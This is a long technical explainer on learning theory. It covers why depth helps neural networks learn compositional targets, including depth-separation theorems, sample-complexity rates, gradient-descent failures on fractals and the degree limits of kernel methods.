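# Why deep networks learn compositional and hierarchical tasks from fewer examples than shallow methods

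## What does it mean to say that depth helps a network learn?

In machine learning theory, the advantage of depth is the idea that neural networks with many layers can learn certain tasks from far fewer examples than shallower networks or simpler statistical methods need. These tasks are compositional, or hierarchical, meaning that the answer depends on the input through a chain of simple steps, as when letters make up words and words make up a sentence with a meaning. The learner sees only inputs and final answers, not the steps in between. Theorists ask whether ordinary training can lead a deep network to discover those steps, and how many fewer examples it then needs.

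### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network turns a list of d numbers, the input x, into an output. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds an offset, and passes every resulting coordinate through a fixed nonlinear function σ. With three layers of weights the formula is

f(x) = w₃ · σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

The formula is computed from the inside out. W₁ forms a weighted sum of the raw inputs for each neuron, σ transforms each sum nonlinearly, W₂ combines the results into new sums, and w₃ combines those into the final answer. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that without σ, two layers reduce to one, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Depth is the number of layers of trainable weights, so the network above has depth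 three. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, meaning a layer of neurons between input and output, so authors who count only hidden layers would give it depth one.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent then repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The goal is low error on new inputs from the same source, and lowering the training loss is only a means to it.

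### Kernel methods, the lazy regime and feature learning

A kernel method also makes predictions by adding up features of the input, but its user fixes the features before training. It sends x through a feature map φ and fits only a linear rule on φ(x). Zhao's example maps two coordinates to five, (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂², x₁x₂), so that a circular boundary in the original plane becomes a flat one that a linear rule can represent. Fitting the rule is as easy as linear regression, but the features are the same whatever the task.

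Random-feature models connect kernels to networks. Take a two-layer network, draw W₁ at random, freeze it, and train only the output weights. As the number of neurons grows, this model approaches a kernel method. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved something more surprising: when the layers become infinitely wide in their setup, a network in which *every* layer trains also follows a fixed kernel. Each hidden neuron changes by a vanishing amount, yet the changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then stays close to its own linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀,

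f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

and the gradient at the start serves as the fixed feature map.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and attributed it more to scale than to width. If the network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, weight changes of order 1/α are enough to fit the answers, so the weights stay close to their starting values. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of these experiments in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They trained a two-layer network of 200 ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs to match a target made of three such neurons. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the target's neurons. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

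The run with α = 0.1 is an example of feature learning, in which training changes the inner layers so that they represent directions or quantities that matter for the task. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) distinguishes a weak sense, in which the network's kernel changes noticeably during training, from a stricter one, in which the kernel must also become better aligned with the task. The stricter sense is the relevant one for depth, because a later layer gains nothing from irrelevant changes in an earlier layer.

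Feature learning does not always help. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (2023) reports that on image tasks, fully connected networks tend to do better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, generally do better when they learn features. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard convolutional networks for vision lost accuracy when trained in the lazy regime.

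### A target built in stages

The function a learner has to recover is its target. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, used a compositional target with eight inputs that is small enough to write out:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

A tree of seven functions, each with two arguments, computes f from eight inputs, x₁ to x₈. Four functions each combine a pair of inputs, two combine those results in pairs, and the last combines their two outputs into f. The six values computed before f are the intermediate features. The training examples contain only x₁ to x₈ and f, not these features.

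If every input is +1 or −1 and every h is multiplication, the pair features are x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and so on, the next stage holds x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the output is the product of all eight inputs. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied a related target for any number of inputs that is a power of two. Importantly, their target includes the products from every stage. For eight inputs, f is a weighted sum of the four pair products, the two fourfold products and the one eightfold product, with weights that give each stage an equal share of the variance.

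A multi-index model is a simpler kind of target, with only one stage of hidden structure. Its output depends on the input through a few weighted sums, f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows and r is much smaller than d. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) treats this as a special case of f(x) = g(Φ(x)) and defines feature learning in general as estimating the map Φ from data. In the eight-input tree, Φ is built in steps, and none of them has to be a weighted sum.

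### Representing, determining and finding

The phrase "depth helps" runs together three questions that have different answers.

Depth can help a network represent the target. A deep network can represent the product tree because the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 lets a layer of squaring neurons compute the product of each pair. Three such layers and output weights therefore give the product of eight inputs. Poggio and colleagues proved that deep networks wired like the tree can approximate such targets with far fewer units than two-layer networks need to approximate functions in general. Results of this type show that good weights exist and do not involve data.

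Depth can reduce the number of examples needed to determine a target, even when the learner has unlimited computing time. For smooth compositional targets, *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a rate at which error falls with more data. The rate depends on the largest number of inputs to any one step, which is two in the tree, and not on d. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) compares ReLU networks of depth two and depth three, with unlimited width, under a rule that picks the best trade-off between training error and the total size of the weights. For some targets, the depth-three rule needs a number of examples polynomial in d, while the depth-two rule needs exponentially many. The proof assumes that the rule can be carried out and does not analyze gradient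 descent.

*Can a practical algorithm find it?* A practical algorithm must at least run in time polynomial in d, and the term usually means gradient descent or a close variant. There may be enough examples to determine the answer but far too few for any such algorithm to find it. In a multi-index model, Bruna and Hsu explain, about dr/ε² examples suffice to locate the relevant directions to accuracy ε, but the method compares an enormous grid of candidate subspaces, which is generally intractable. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps in Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2026) describes such a statistical-to-computational gap as a regime where learning is possible in principle but conjectured to be impossible for every polynomial-time algorithm.

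The three answers can differ widely when the label is the product of an unknown subset of d inputs, each ±1. A network can represent this label. There are 2^d candidate subsets, and each random example eliminates about half of those that remain, so a few more than d examples determine the right one. But the label is uncorrelated with every product except the correct one, and a network that has found half of the subset does no better than one that has found nothing. Gradient descent, which proceeds by small improvements, therefore has almost no signal to follow. An algebraic method finds the subset quickly when the labels are free of noise, but it works nothing like training a network. In the target of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, the label correlates with every pair product, and a learner can pick those up before moving on to larger ones.

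Depth helps a network *learn* a given target if a deep network, trained by some gradient method, reaches low error with a moderate number of examples and steps, while a specified weaker learner does not. This is a claim about what training can find. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, warned against inferring it only from results about what networks can represent.

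### Counting examples in powers of the dimension

Sample complexity is the number of training examples n that a method needs to reach a given error. Theorists usually write n as a power of the input dimension, n = d^κ, because they study inputs with many coordinates, and they compare methods by the sample exponent κ = log n / log d. A small difference in κ can greatly change the number of examples needed. At d = 100, d^1.5 is 1,000 examples, d^2 is 10,000 and d^4 is 100 million. At d = 1,000, the same exponents give about 32,000, one million and one trillion.

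The exponent leaves out constant factors. A method that needs 50·d^1.5 examples has a smaller exponent than one that needs d^2, but it uses less data only once d exceeds 2,500. Theorems about κ describe what happens as d grows, so a simulation at d = 100 may not match them closely.

For many methods, the degree of the target sets the exponent. For Gaussian inputs (independent bell-curve variables), the right measure is the Hermite degree. The Hermite polynomials of a single variable z include z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The product of any two different ones averages to zero over Gaussian z, so they split a function into parts that do not overlap. The degree-k part is what a polynomial of degree k can capture and no polynomial of lower degree can. These degrees may not be obvious from the function's formula. For example, z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a degree-one part as well as a degree-three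 part. With many inputs, x₁x₂ has degree two and x₁x₂x₃ has degree three. For ±1 inputs, the degree of a product is the number of distinct inputs multiplied together.

High-degree functions are hard to learn because there are so many candidate products of inputs. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 products of two and 161,700 products of three, and the number of products of k out of d inputs grows like d^k. A kernel method can't single out the few products that matter, which is roughly why it needs about d^k examples to learn the degree-k part of a general target.

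Gradient descent in a network can do better, but the *lowest* degree present then becomes important. Theorists call the smallest nonzero Hermite degree of a target, ignoring the constant term, its information exponent. It is one for z³, two for z² and three for z³ − 3z. Bruna and Hsu show why it matters for a target that depends on a single direction. Let m be the overlap between the network's current direction and the true one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The agreement between the two functions is a sum of terms α_k² m^k, where α_k is the size of the degree-k part. In d = 100 dimensions, a random starting direction has an overlap of about 0.1. A degree-one part therefore gives a starting signal of order 0.1, while a target with nothing below degree three gives one of order 0.001, and the gap widens as d grows. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational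 Gaps in Single- and Multi-Index Models* cites a matching result that methods using only averages of the label times some function of the input need at least on the order of d^(ℓ/2) examples when the information exponent ℓ is two or more. For ℓ = 4 and d = 100, that is 10,000.

### Three things called "shallow"

"Shallow" means different things in different proofs that deep methods beat shallow ones. In some, it means a kernel method, including random features and networks in the lazy regime. For Parkinson and colleagues, and for Poggio and colleagues, it means a two-layer network. For Ren and colleagues, it means any network whose number of layers stays fixed as d grows, so a network with ten layers at every d counts as shallow.

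Showing that deep networks outperform one of these methods does not show that they outperform the others. A kernel method may fail on a target only because its features are fixed, in which case a two-layer network that learns features could succeed, and the failure would not show a benefit of depth. A target that two-layer networks fail to learn may need only three layers, so it gives no reason to use thirty. The constant-depth result of Ren and colleagues includes two-layer networks, but only those with smooth activation functions and limits on the size of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. The result also holds only for sufficiently large input dimension d, so five layers could still do well on inputs of practical size. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) tests a kernel method, a two-layer network and a three-layer network on the same target,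 which is the cleanest way to separate the gain from learning features from the gain from adding a layer.

### Why the exact answers come from artificial data

Proving how many examples a network needs requires knowing the target function and the distribution of the inputs. Nobody can write down either for photographs or English prose. Simon and colleagues observe that every weight and gradient in a training run can be measured, but that no one has found a simple description of real data distributions. There is also no agreed list of a photograph's intermediate features to compare with those a network has found.

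Artificial inputs remove these obstacles. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so Bruna and Hsu could reduce a problem with d unknowns to the single overlap m. A sum of many independent features is also nearly Gaussian, so the Hermite tools that work on the first layer also work on the next. Dandi and colleagues also rely on the fact that a few unusual examples do not dominate low-degree polynomials of Gaussian inputs. They note that without this property, counting parameters can give the wrong number of examples. For uniformly random ±1 inputs, the products of different subsets of coordinates are uncorrelated, so an expansion in these products can replace the Hermite expansion. In tree-generated data, a researcher writes random rules that expand a label into hidden symbols, and those into further symbols, until they form the input sequence. The intermediate features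 are then known exactly, so one can test each layer of a trained network for them.

These theoretical results rely on simplified training as well as simplified inputs. Dandi and colleagues proved their main theorem for a network trained one layer at a time because they could not fully analyze gradient descent on all layers of a deep network. Simon and colleagues judge that each solvable nonlinear model captures part of the learning process and that no common framework joins them. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) relaxes the assumption of Gaussian inputs to allow any rotationally symmetric distribution, but images and text lack this symmetry.

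## If a deep network can represent a function, does that make it learnable?

The best-known arguments for depth identify functions that a small deep network can represent exactly but a shallower one can match only with an enormous number of neurons. Statisticians have used this difference in size to show that deep networks can learn from fewer examples, assuming that training finds the best-fitting network. For some functions, gradient descent cannot find that network even though it exists.

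### Folding a line ten times

Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth has a single input, so one can count everything in it. The starting point is the tent map T, which takes a number z between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½, and then falls back to 0. Two ReLU neurons compute it:

T(z) = 2σ(z) − 4σ(z − ½).

Applying T to its own output produces two tents. As z goes from 0 to ½, T(z) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(z)) traces a whole tent. As z goes from ½ to 1, T(z) falls back to 0, and T(T(z)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after L applications the graph has 2^(L−1) peaks and 2^L straight pieces.

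With L = 10, the sawtooth has 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. A network of depth eleven can compute it with 20 neurons, using one hidden layer of two neurons per application. The output of a two-layer ReLU network is a weighted sum of its neurons, and each neuron adds at most one kink, at the point where its input crosses zero. A two-layer network with w neurons therefore has at most w + 1 straight pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 neurons to reproduce the sawtooth. With L = 20, the deep network needs 40 neurons and the two-layer network needs more than a million.

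The same counting works for any depth. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows that adding two functions with j and k pieces gives at most j + k pieces, while composing them can give jk. Widening a layer adds functions and stacking layers composes them, so a ReLU network with l layers of m neurons has at most about (2m)^l pieces. This bound grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

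Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that a smaller network cannot even come close to the sawtooth. He counted how often each function crosses the level ½. The sawtooth with L = 10 crosses it once on every piece, which divides the input range into 1,025 intervals on which the sawtooth is alternately below and above ½. A two-layer network with 100 neurons can cross the level at most 101 times, so it stays on one side over long runs of intervals. By Telgarsky's inequality, it is on the opposite side of ½ from the sawtooth throughout at least 40 percent of the intervals.

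Telgarsky's general theorem is that, for every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons. The first network is much deeper than the others. For k = 10, it has 2,008 layers, compared with at most 10 for the others.

The sawtooth is also very steep, because each application of T doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 at L = 10. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's complexity by a norm that grows with the size of its weights, instead of by its number of neurons. By that measure, a network of depth two or more needs a norm that grows exponentially with L to represent the sawtooth, and depth helps little or not at all. Practitioners often penalize large weights during training, so the number of neurons is not obviously the better measure.

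### Adding a single layer

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the number of neurons a network needs to approximate a function. Their target depends, roughly, on the input's distance from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. A three-layer network can first compute the distance and then apply a function of one variable to it, whereas a two-layer network needs a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension d. Amit Daniely gave a second example in 2017, in which the intermediate feature is the inner product of two vectors. Both targets apply one function to one intermediate feature, which is the simplest form of composition.

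For ten years, nobody had proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had three or more layers. Safran proved such separations in *Every Layer Counts* (August 2026). For every depth k ≥ 2, Safran constructed a function that a ReLU network of depth k + 1 computes with width at most a constant times d⁴. A network of depth k has a squared error of at least 1/24 on this function unless its width exceeds 2^d / (2d(k − 1)). For d = 40 and k = 3, this minimum width is 6.9 billion neurons, while d⁴ is 2.56 million.

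The construction takes a function that is hard for networks one layer shallower and places 2^d small copies of it around the corners of a cube. Safran shifts the corners slightly so that no flat plane can cut through more than d of the copies. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off across one such plane, so a narrow first layer leaves most of the copies uncut. On each uncut copy the first layer is linear and can be merged into the second, so the network has in effect one layer fewer there. The argument repeats until no hidden layers remain.

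The theorem places no limit on the weights of the shallower network, but it relies on unusual inputs, which all lie at a distance from the origin that is exponential in d³. Shrinking them to an ordinary scale would make the target exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. This matters because, according to a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues that Safran cites, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy when inputs are uniform on a cube. Gal Vardi and Shamir showed that, once the shallower network has at least four layers, proving an exponential separation on well-behaved inputs would settle long-open problems about circuits built from threshold gates. Safran did prove a separation between depths four and three on the ordinary cube [−1, 1]^d for a target with a moderate slope, but it applies only to networks that match the target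 exactly.

### Functions of two inputs at a time

The separations above concern functions designed to be hard. Poggio and colleagues started from a structure that natural tasks might share, in which each step combines only a few quantities. Their example is the tree from the previous section, which has eight inputs and seven two-argument functions.

The saving arises because a function of more variables takes many more numbers to describe. Suppose each of the seven functions is Lipschitz with constant one, meaning its output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. To approximate such a function of two inputs to within ε, one can cut the square of possible inputs into cells of side ε and store one value for each, which takes about ε⁻² numbers. The same method takes about ε⁻⁸ numbers for a function of eight inputs. With ε = 0.1, the counts are 100 and 100 million.

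A deep network wired like the tree can approximate each of the seven functions separately, using about 700 numbers in total. Each stage adds its own error to the largest one it receives, so after three stages the total error could reach 0.3. Keeping it at 0.1 requires an error of at most 1/30 at every stage, which takes 900 numbers for each function, or 6,300 in total.

In general, the error of a network with M parameters falls as M^(−α/t) when it approximates a function of t inputs with α derivatives (α = 1 for a Lipschitz function). *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work showing that the same formula holds for a composition, with t and α taken from the component function that is hardest to approximate. The error therefore falls as M^(−1/2) for the binary tree, however many inputs it has,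 and as M^(−1/8) for a general Lipschitz function of eight inputs. The input dimension d affects the tree's total parameter count only through the number of component functions, which is d − 1. Poggio and colleagues point out that deep convolutional networks are a special case, and that the advantage comes mainly from each unit having few inputs and much less from units sharing weights.

The figure of 100 million applies to the hardest Lipschitz function of eight inputs, and a given tree-structured function may be much easier. If all seven functions were sums, for example, the tree would be linear, and any network could represent it with a handful of neurons. The comparison shows that a deep network can approximate every function of this form with relatively few neurons, but not that a two-layer network fails on any given one.

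### From fewer parameters to fewer examples

A model with fewer parameters takes fewer examples to fit. For a model with M parameters fitted to n noisy examples, the squared error combines the squared approximation error, which falls as M grows, with an estimation error of about M/n.

For the Lipschitz binary tree, the approximation error is M^(−1/2), so the total squared error is about 1/M + M/n. Choosing M = √n minimizes this at about n^(−1/2). For a general Lipschitz function of eight inputs, the total squared error is about M^(−1/4) + M/n, and the best choice, M = n^(4/5), gives about n^(−1/5).

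With 10,000 examples, the formulas give a squared error of 0.01 for the tree and 0.16 for the general function. Reducing the general function's error to 0.01 takes 10 billion examples, a million times as many. This difference comes entirely from knowing that the target is a composition of two-argument functions, and the learner does not need to know what those functions are.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that for a broad class of compositional targets, a suitably designed deep ReLU network fitted to n examples attains the best possible convergence rate for that class, up to factors of log n. In this theory, the network's depth should grow with n.

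The function that is hardest to estimate sets the rate for the whole composition. If one of the seven functions in the tree took four inputs, the squared error would fall only as n^(−1/3). A rough function late in the chain also slows learning, because it magnifies the errors in its inputs. If the last function behaved like a square root near zero, an error of 0.01 in its input could become an error of 0.1 in the output. The rate would again be n^(−1/3), even if every other function were Lipschitz.

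Schmidt-Hieber's networks are sparse, meaning most possible connections are missing, whereas practitioners usually train fully connected networks, which have every connection. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* removes the sparsity restriction. A fully connected network has roughly width squared times depth weights, and earlier proofs used networks so wide that the extra weights slowed the rate. For a general Lipschitz function of eight inputs, the earlier proof gave a rate of n^(−1/9), and a narrower network recovers n^(−1/5). The bound still includes a factor of (log n)⁴, which is about 7,200 at n = 10,000, so the theorem describes how fast the error falls as data accumulate but gives no useful estimate of its size.

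### Why a fixed kernel falls short

Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) proved in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* that Gaussian-process regression, an important family of kernel methods, cannot reach the rates that deep networks achieve for compositions. Those rates therefore distinguish deep networks from at least this family. Gaussian-process regression starts with a probability distribution over functions, specified by the covariance between a function's values at any two inputs, and updates it on the data. The covariance acts as the kernel, and the average prediction is the same as that of a regularized kernel fit.

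The targets in the proof are generalized additive functions, f(x) = h(h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d)), which apply a separate function to each input, add the results, and apply another function to the sum. For these functions, every Gaussian process with mean zero, whatever its covariance, learns more slowly than the best possible rate by a factor that grows as a power of n.

A possible reason is that the method's average prediction is a linear function of the training labels. For any such method, the error on an average of several targets is at most the largest of its errors on the individual targets. A linear method that learned every generalized additive function quickly would therefore also have to learn every average of these functions quickly, and there are many more such averages than generalized additive functions. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is not generalized additive, but it is the average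 of four functions that are: (x₁ + x₂)², −(x₁ − x₂)², (x₃ + x₄)² and −(x₃ − x₄)².

A deep Gaussian process avoids the problem by giving each function in the composition its own Gaussian process. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) develops such models for general compositions, including generalized additive functions. Giordano and colleagues use their lower bound to show that deep processes can outperform ordinary Gaussian processes, which are shallow kernel methods, on compositional targets.

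### Very wide networks and curved features

Modern networks often have more weights (M) than training examples (n), which makes the term M/n larger than one and the bound useless. Huang and colleagues replaced the number of parameters with a limit K on the product of the layers' weight norms, so their networks can be arbitrarily wide. A larger K improves the approximation but increases the estimation error, which is about K/√n, and the best K balances the two.

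Huang and colleagues' formula gives a squared error of about n^(−1/20) for the Lipschitz tree with eight inputs and n^(−1/39) for a general Lipschitz function of eight inputs. The compositional structure still helps, but both guarantees are far weaker than those from parameter counting. With 10,000 examples, the tree's error bound is 0.63, compared with 0.01 from parameter counting. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their rates are the best possible, so the slow rate may come from the proof technique and not the networks.

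Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, asked when composition reduces the number of examples at all. Composition by itself restricts nothing, since any function f is the composition of f with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The inner function has to be simple. Hammond studied targets of the form

f(x) = g(Ax + Δh(x)),

where A is a matrix that reduces d inputs to k features, Δh is a nonlinear correction of size ε, and g is smooth. With ε = 0 this is a multi-index model.

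The measure of difficulty is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the whole class to accuracy δ. Hammond bounded it by a sum of three terms: about kd log(1/δ) for the entries of A, (1/δ)^(k/s) for a function g of k features with s derivatives, and (ε/δ)^(d/r) for a correction with r derivatives. Only the last term has d in the exponent. If ε is small compared with the accuracy required, the problem behaves like one with k inputs. If ε is large, it is as hard as a problem with d inputs, and Hammond showed that this difficulty does not come from a loose bound.

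The correction is small when the data lie near a gently curved k-dimensional surface and the target depends only on the nearest point of that surface. In that case ε grows in proportion to the curvature. One could in principle check these conditions on data, but the theorem also requires the correction to have more than d/2 derivatives, which is a strong requirement when d is large.

### The best-fitting network has to be found

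The guarantees for networks in the last three subsections apply to the network that fits the training examples best among all those allowed. Gradient descent does not search all of them, and it succeeds only if the gradient leads it to one that fits well. Telgarsky's sawtooth needs few weights, and Telgarsky also proved that determining a network with few weights and layers takes a moderate number of examples. But gradient descent will still fail to learn the sawtooth if the gradient gives it no useful signal.

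Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this problem on fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. Their main proof uses the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After s stages, 2^s short intervals remain. Positive examples come from these intervals and negative examples from the gaps.

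A deep network can classify the points perfectly in the same way that it builds a sawtooth. Each block of layers folds one half of the set onto the other, so the next block can handle both at once. For s = 10, a network of width 10 and depth 21 is enough. A two-layer network needs at least 512 neurons, because each neuron adds only one straight piece to the function.

The difficulty of training depends on where the negative examples are. The gaps from the first stage are wide and those from the last stage are tiny. Let p_j be the share of negative examples in the gaps removed at stage j. If half of all examples are positive, a classifier that checks only the first j stages has accuracy

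P(j) = ½ + ½(p₁ + … + p_j).

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call P the approximation curve. When P rises early, a fairly shallow network already does well, and more layers improve on it by handling finer gaps. When P stays at ½ until the last stage, no partial solution does better than random guessing.

In that last case, the gradient at a random starting point is zero. The intervals that survive j stages have a total length of (2/3)^j, which is 0.0003 for j = 20. For large enough j, a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to have a neuron whose kink is inside one of these intervals. With no kinks there, the network is a straight line on each surviving interval.

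Each of these intervals also contains equal amounts of positive and negative data, and by symmetry both kinds have their average position at the interval's center. A straight line therefore takes the same average value on the positive examples as on the negative ones, so tilting or shifting it doesn't change the average loss. Because this is true on every interval, no small change to any weight reduces the loss, and the network's error stays at ½.

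The theorem also covers the cases in between. With high probability, no entry in the gradient of the weights exceeds 5(P(j) − ½) for any j above log(4Dw²/δ)/log(3/2), where D is the network's depth, w its width and δ the allowed probability of failure. Only negative examples in the coarse gaps contribute to the signal. For a network of depth five and width 100, with δ = 0.1, j must be at least 36 stages.

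At that stage the intervals are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ wide, too narrow for standard 64-bit arithmetic to resolve near 1. The formal result thus concerns an idealized limit, and experiments are needed to test whether the effect appears in fractals of realistic size.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz then connected this to depth. A network of depth about 2j can check the first j stages, so if every network much shallower than the fractal does little better than guessing, P(j) must be close to ½ for the coarse stages. The gradient is then close to zero too. So if shallower networks cannot do even slightly better than chance on a Cantor distribution, deep networks cannot learn it from a standard random start. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the same holds for all distributions.

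### Coarse and fine fractals in practice

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on four two-dimensional fractals with five stages each. They used 50,000 training examples, a million steps of the Adam optimizer, and widths from 10 to 400. Negative examples were spread evenly over the stages in the coarse version and concentrated at the end in the finest of six versions. The table gives the best test accuracy over all widths.

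| Fractal | One hidden layer, coarse data | Five hidden layers, coarse data | Five hidden layers, finest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek | 68% | 86% | 59% |

On coarse data, deeper networks did clearly better on all four fractals, so depth helped in training as well as in principle. On fine data, the same architecture fell to within ten points of guessing on two fractals and lost 21 points on the Cantor set. Performance on the Sierpinski triangle did not drop once the network was wide enough, possibly because a fractal with three copies per stage is still a small problem at five stages. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used the best test result from each run, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

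In each row, the last two columns involve the same fractal and networks with the same number of layers, and differ only in the distribution of the examples. A claim that a network can learn a function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution.

The theorem is narrower than the experiments, covering only the one-dimensional Cantor set, one way of choosing the initial weights, and the gradient at the starting point. Gradient descent on the exact average loss cannot leave that point because its first step is zero. Training on random batches adds noise that could in principle carry the weights to a region with a usable gradient, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this is very unlikely because the loss is flat around almost every starting point. Their argument does not cover a learner that starts near the folding solution or receives labels for the intermediate stages.

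### A weak signal is enough

Two years later, Malach and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for inputs spread uniformly over a cube. They showed that gradient descent on a network of any depth, with a polynomial number of weights and steps, barely reduces the loss if no three-layer ReLU network, even a very wide one, can do noticeably better on the target than a constant guess.

Telgarsky's sawtooth is one of the functions they showed gradient descent cannot learn, for a reason similar to the one for the Cantor set. If each input is labeled +1 or −1 according to whether the sawtooth is above or below ½, the labels alternate over intervals of width about 2^(−L). The gradient of a network with ordinary initial weights varies smoothly with the input and hardly changes from one interval to the next. The contributions of neighboring intervals have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, and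 the remainder halves with each additional composition.

This theorem allows three-layer networks whose width grows exponentially with the input dimension. In high dimensions, such networks can approximate almost any reasonable function, so the theorem's condition for failure rarely holds. The theorem is most informative for functions that oscillate rapidly in a few variables.

Malach and colleagues proved a companion result for statistical-query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of targets to slightly better than chance if and only if some kernel class can approximate the targets slightly better than chance. The kernel may depend on the class of targets and on the input distribution, so a standard kernel method may not learn them.

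Under both theorems, the shallow model needs only a small advantage over guessing, so depth can still make a large difference in the final error. A shallow model might explain 5 percent of a target, while a deep one starts from the same weak signal and learns the rest. Ren and colleagues proved a separation of this type that accounts for the training algorithm. Constant-depth networks have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on their target, while a deeper network learns it, starting with the pair products.

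## How much of the gain comes from learning features, and how much from depth?

Unlike a kernel method, a deep network can learn features, and it also has more layers. Learning features accounts for nearly all of the gain on the targets that theorists have studied most, and a two-layer network can learn features too.

### The degree limit on kernel methods

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, studied inputs drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional sphere or from the corners of a cube, where every coordinate is ±1. They showed that with n = d^κ examples, a kernel method learns the part of the target up to degree κ and essentially nothing above it. For example, if κ = 2.5, it learns the linear and quadratic parts, and its error equals the variance of the cubic and higher parts. Random-feature models follow the same rule, except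 that the degree depends on the smaller of the number of examples and the number of features. In their 2025 work on depth, Dandi and colleagues apply the rule to Gaussian inputs, using the Hermite degree.

The limit follows from a counting argument. A kernel method trained on n examples predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, each measuring the similarity between a new input and one training example. Every function it can learn from those examples therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions. For inputs with d coordinates, each ±1, there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! products of ℓ coordinates, all uncorrelated with each other. Each product has some share in an n-dimensional space, and these shares sum to at most n.

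If the similarity depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, the kernel treats all coordinates alike. On average over random training sets, a kernel method can then capture the same share of every product of ℓ coordinates. With d = 100 and 10,000 examples, that average share is at most about 6 percent for a product of three coordinates (10,000 out of 161,700) and 0.3 percent for a product of four. These limits hold even if someone who knows the target chooses the weights.

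The same count explains why a kernel method does learn the lower degrees. A kernel has a fixed total weight to spread over all polynomials, so each polynomial of degree ℓ receives a weight of about d^(−ℓ). Kernel ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large coefficients, recovers roughly a fraction

1 / (1 + γd^ℓ/n)

of each degree-ℓ part, where γ is a constant that combines the penalty with the kernel's high-degree weight. With d = 100, n = 100,000 and γ = 1, the fraction is 0.91 for degree two, 0.09 for degree three and 0.001 for degree four.

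The limit applies even to targets with a very simple structure. Mei and colleagues fitted random-feature models to a target in d = 50 dimensions that depended on a single direction through a degree-four polynomial. Identifying the direction means determining only about 50 numbers, yet the error stayed clearly above zero even with about d³ = 125,000 examples and as many features. The theorem implies that full recovery requires many more than d⁴ = 6.25 million of each. A kernel designed for this target could do far better, but its designer would need to know the direction in advance.

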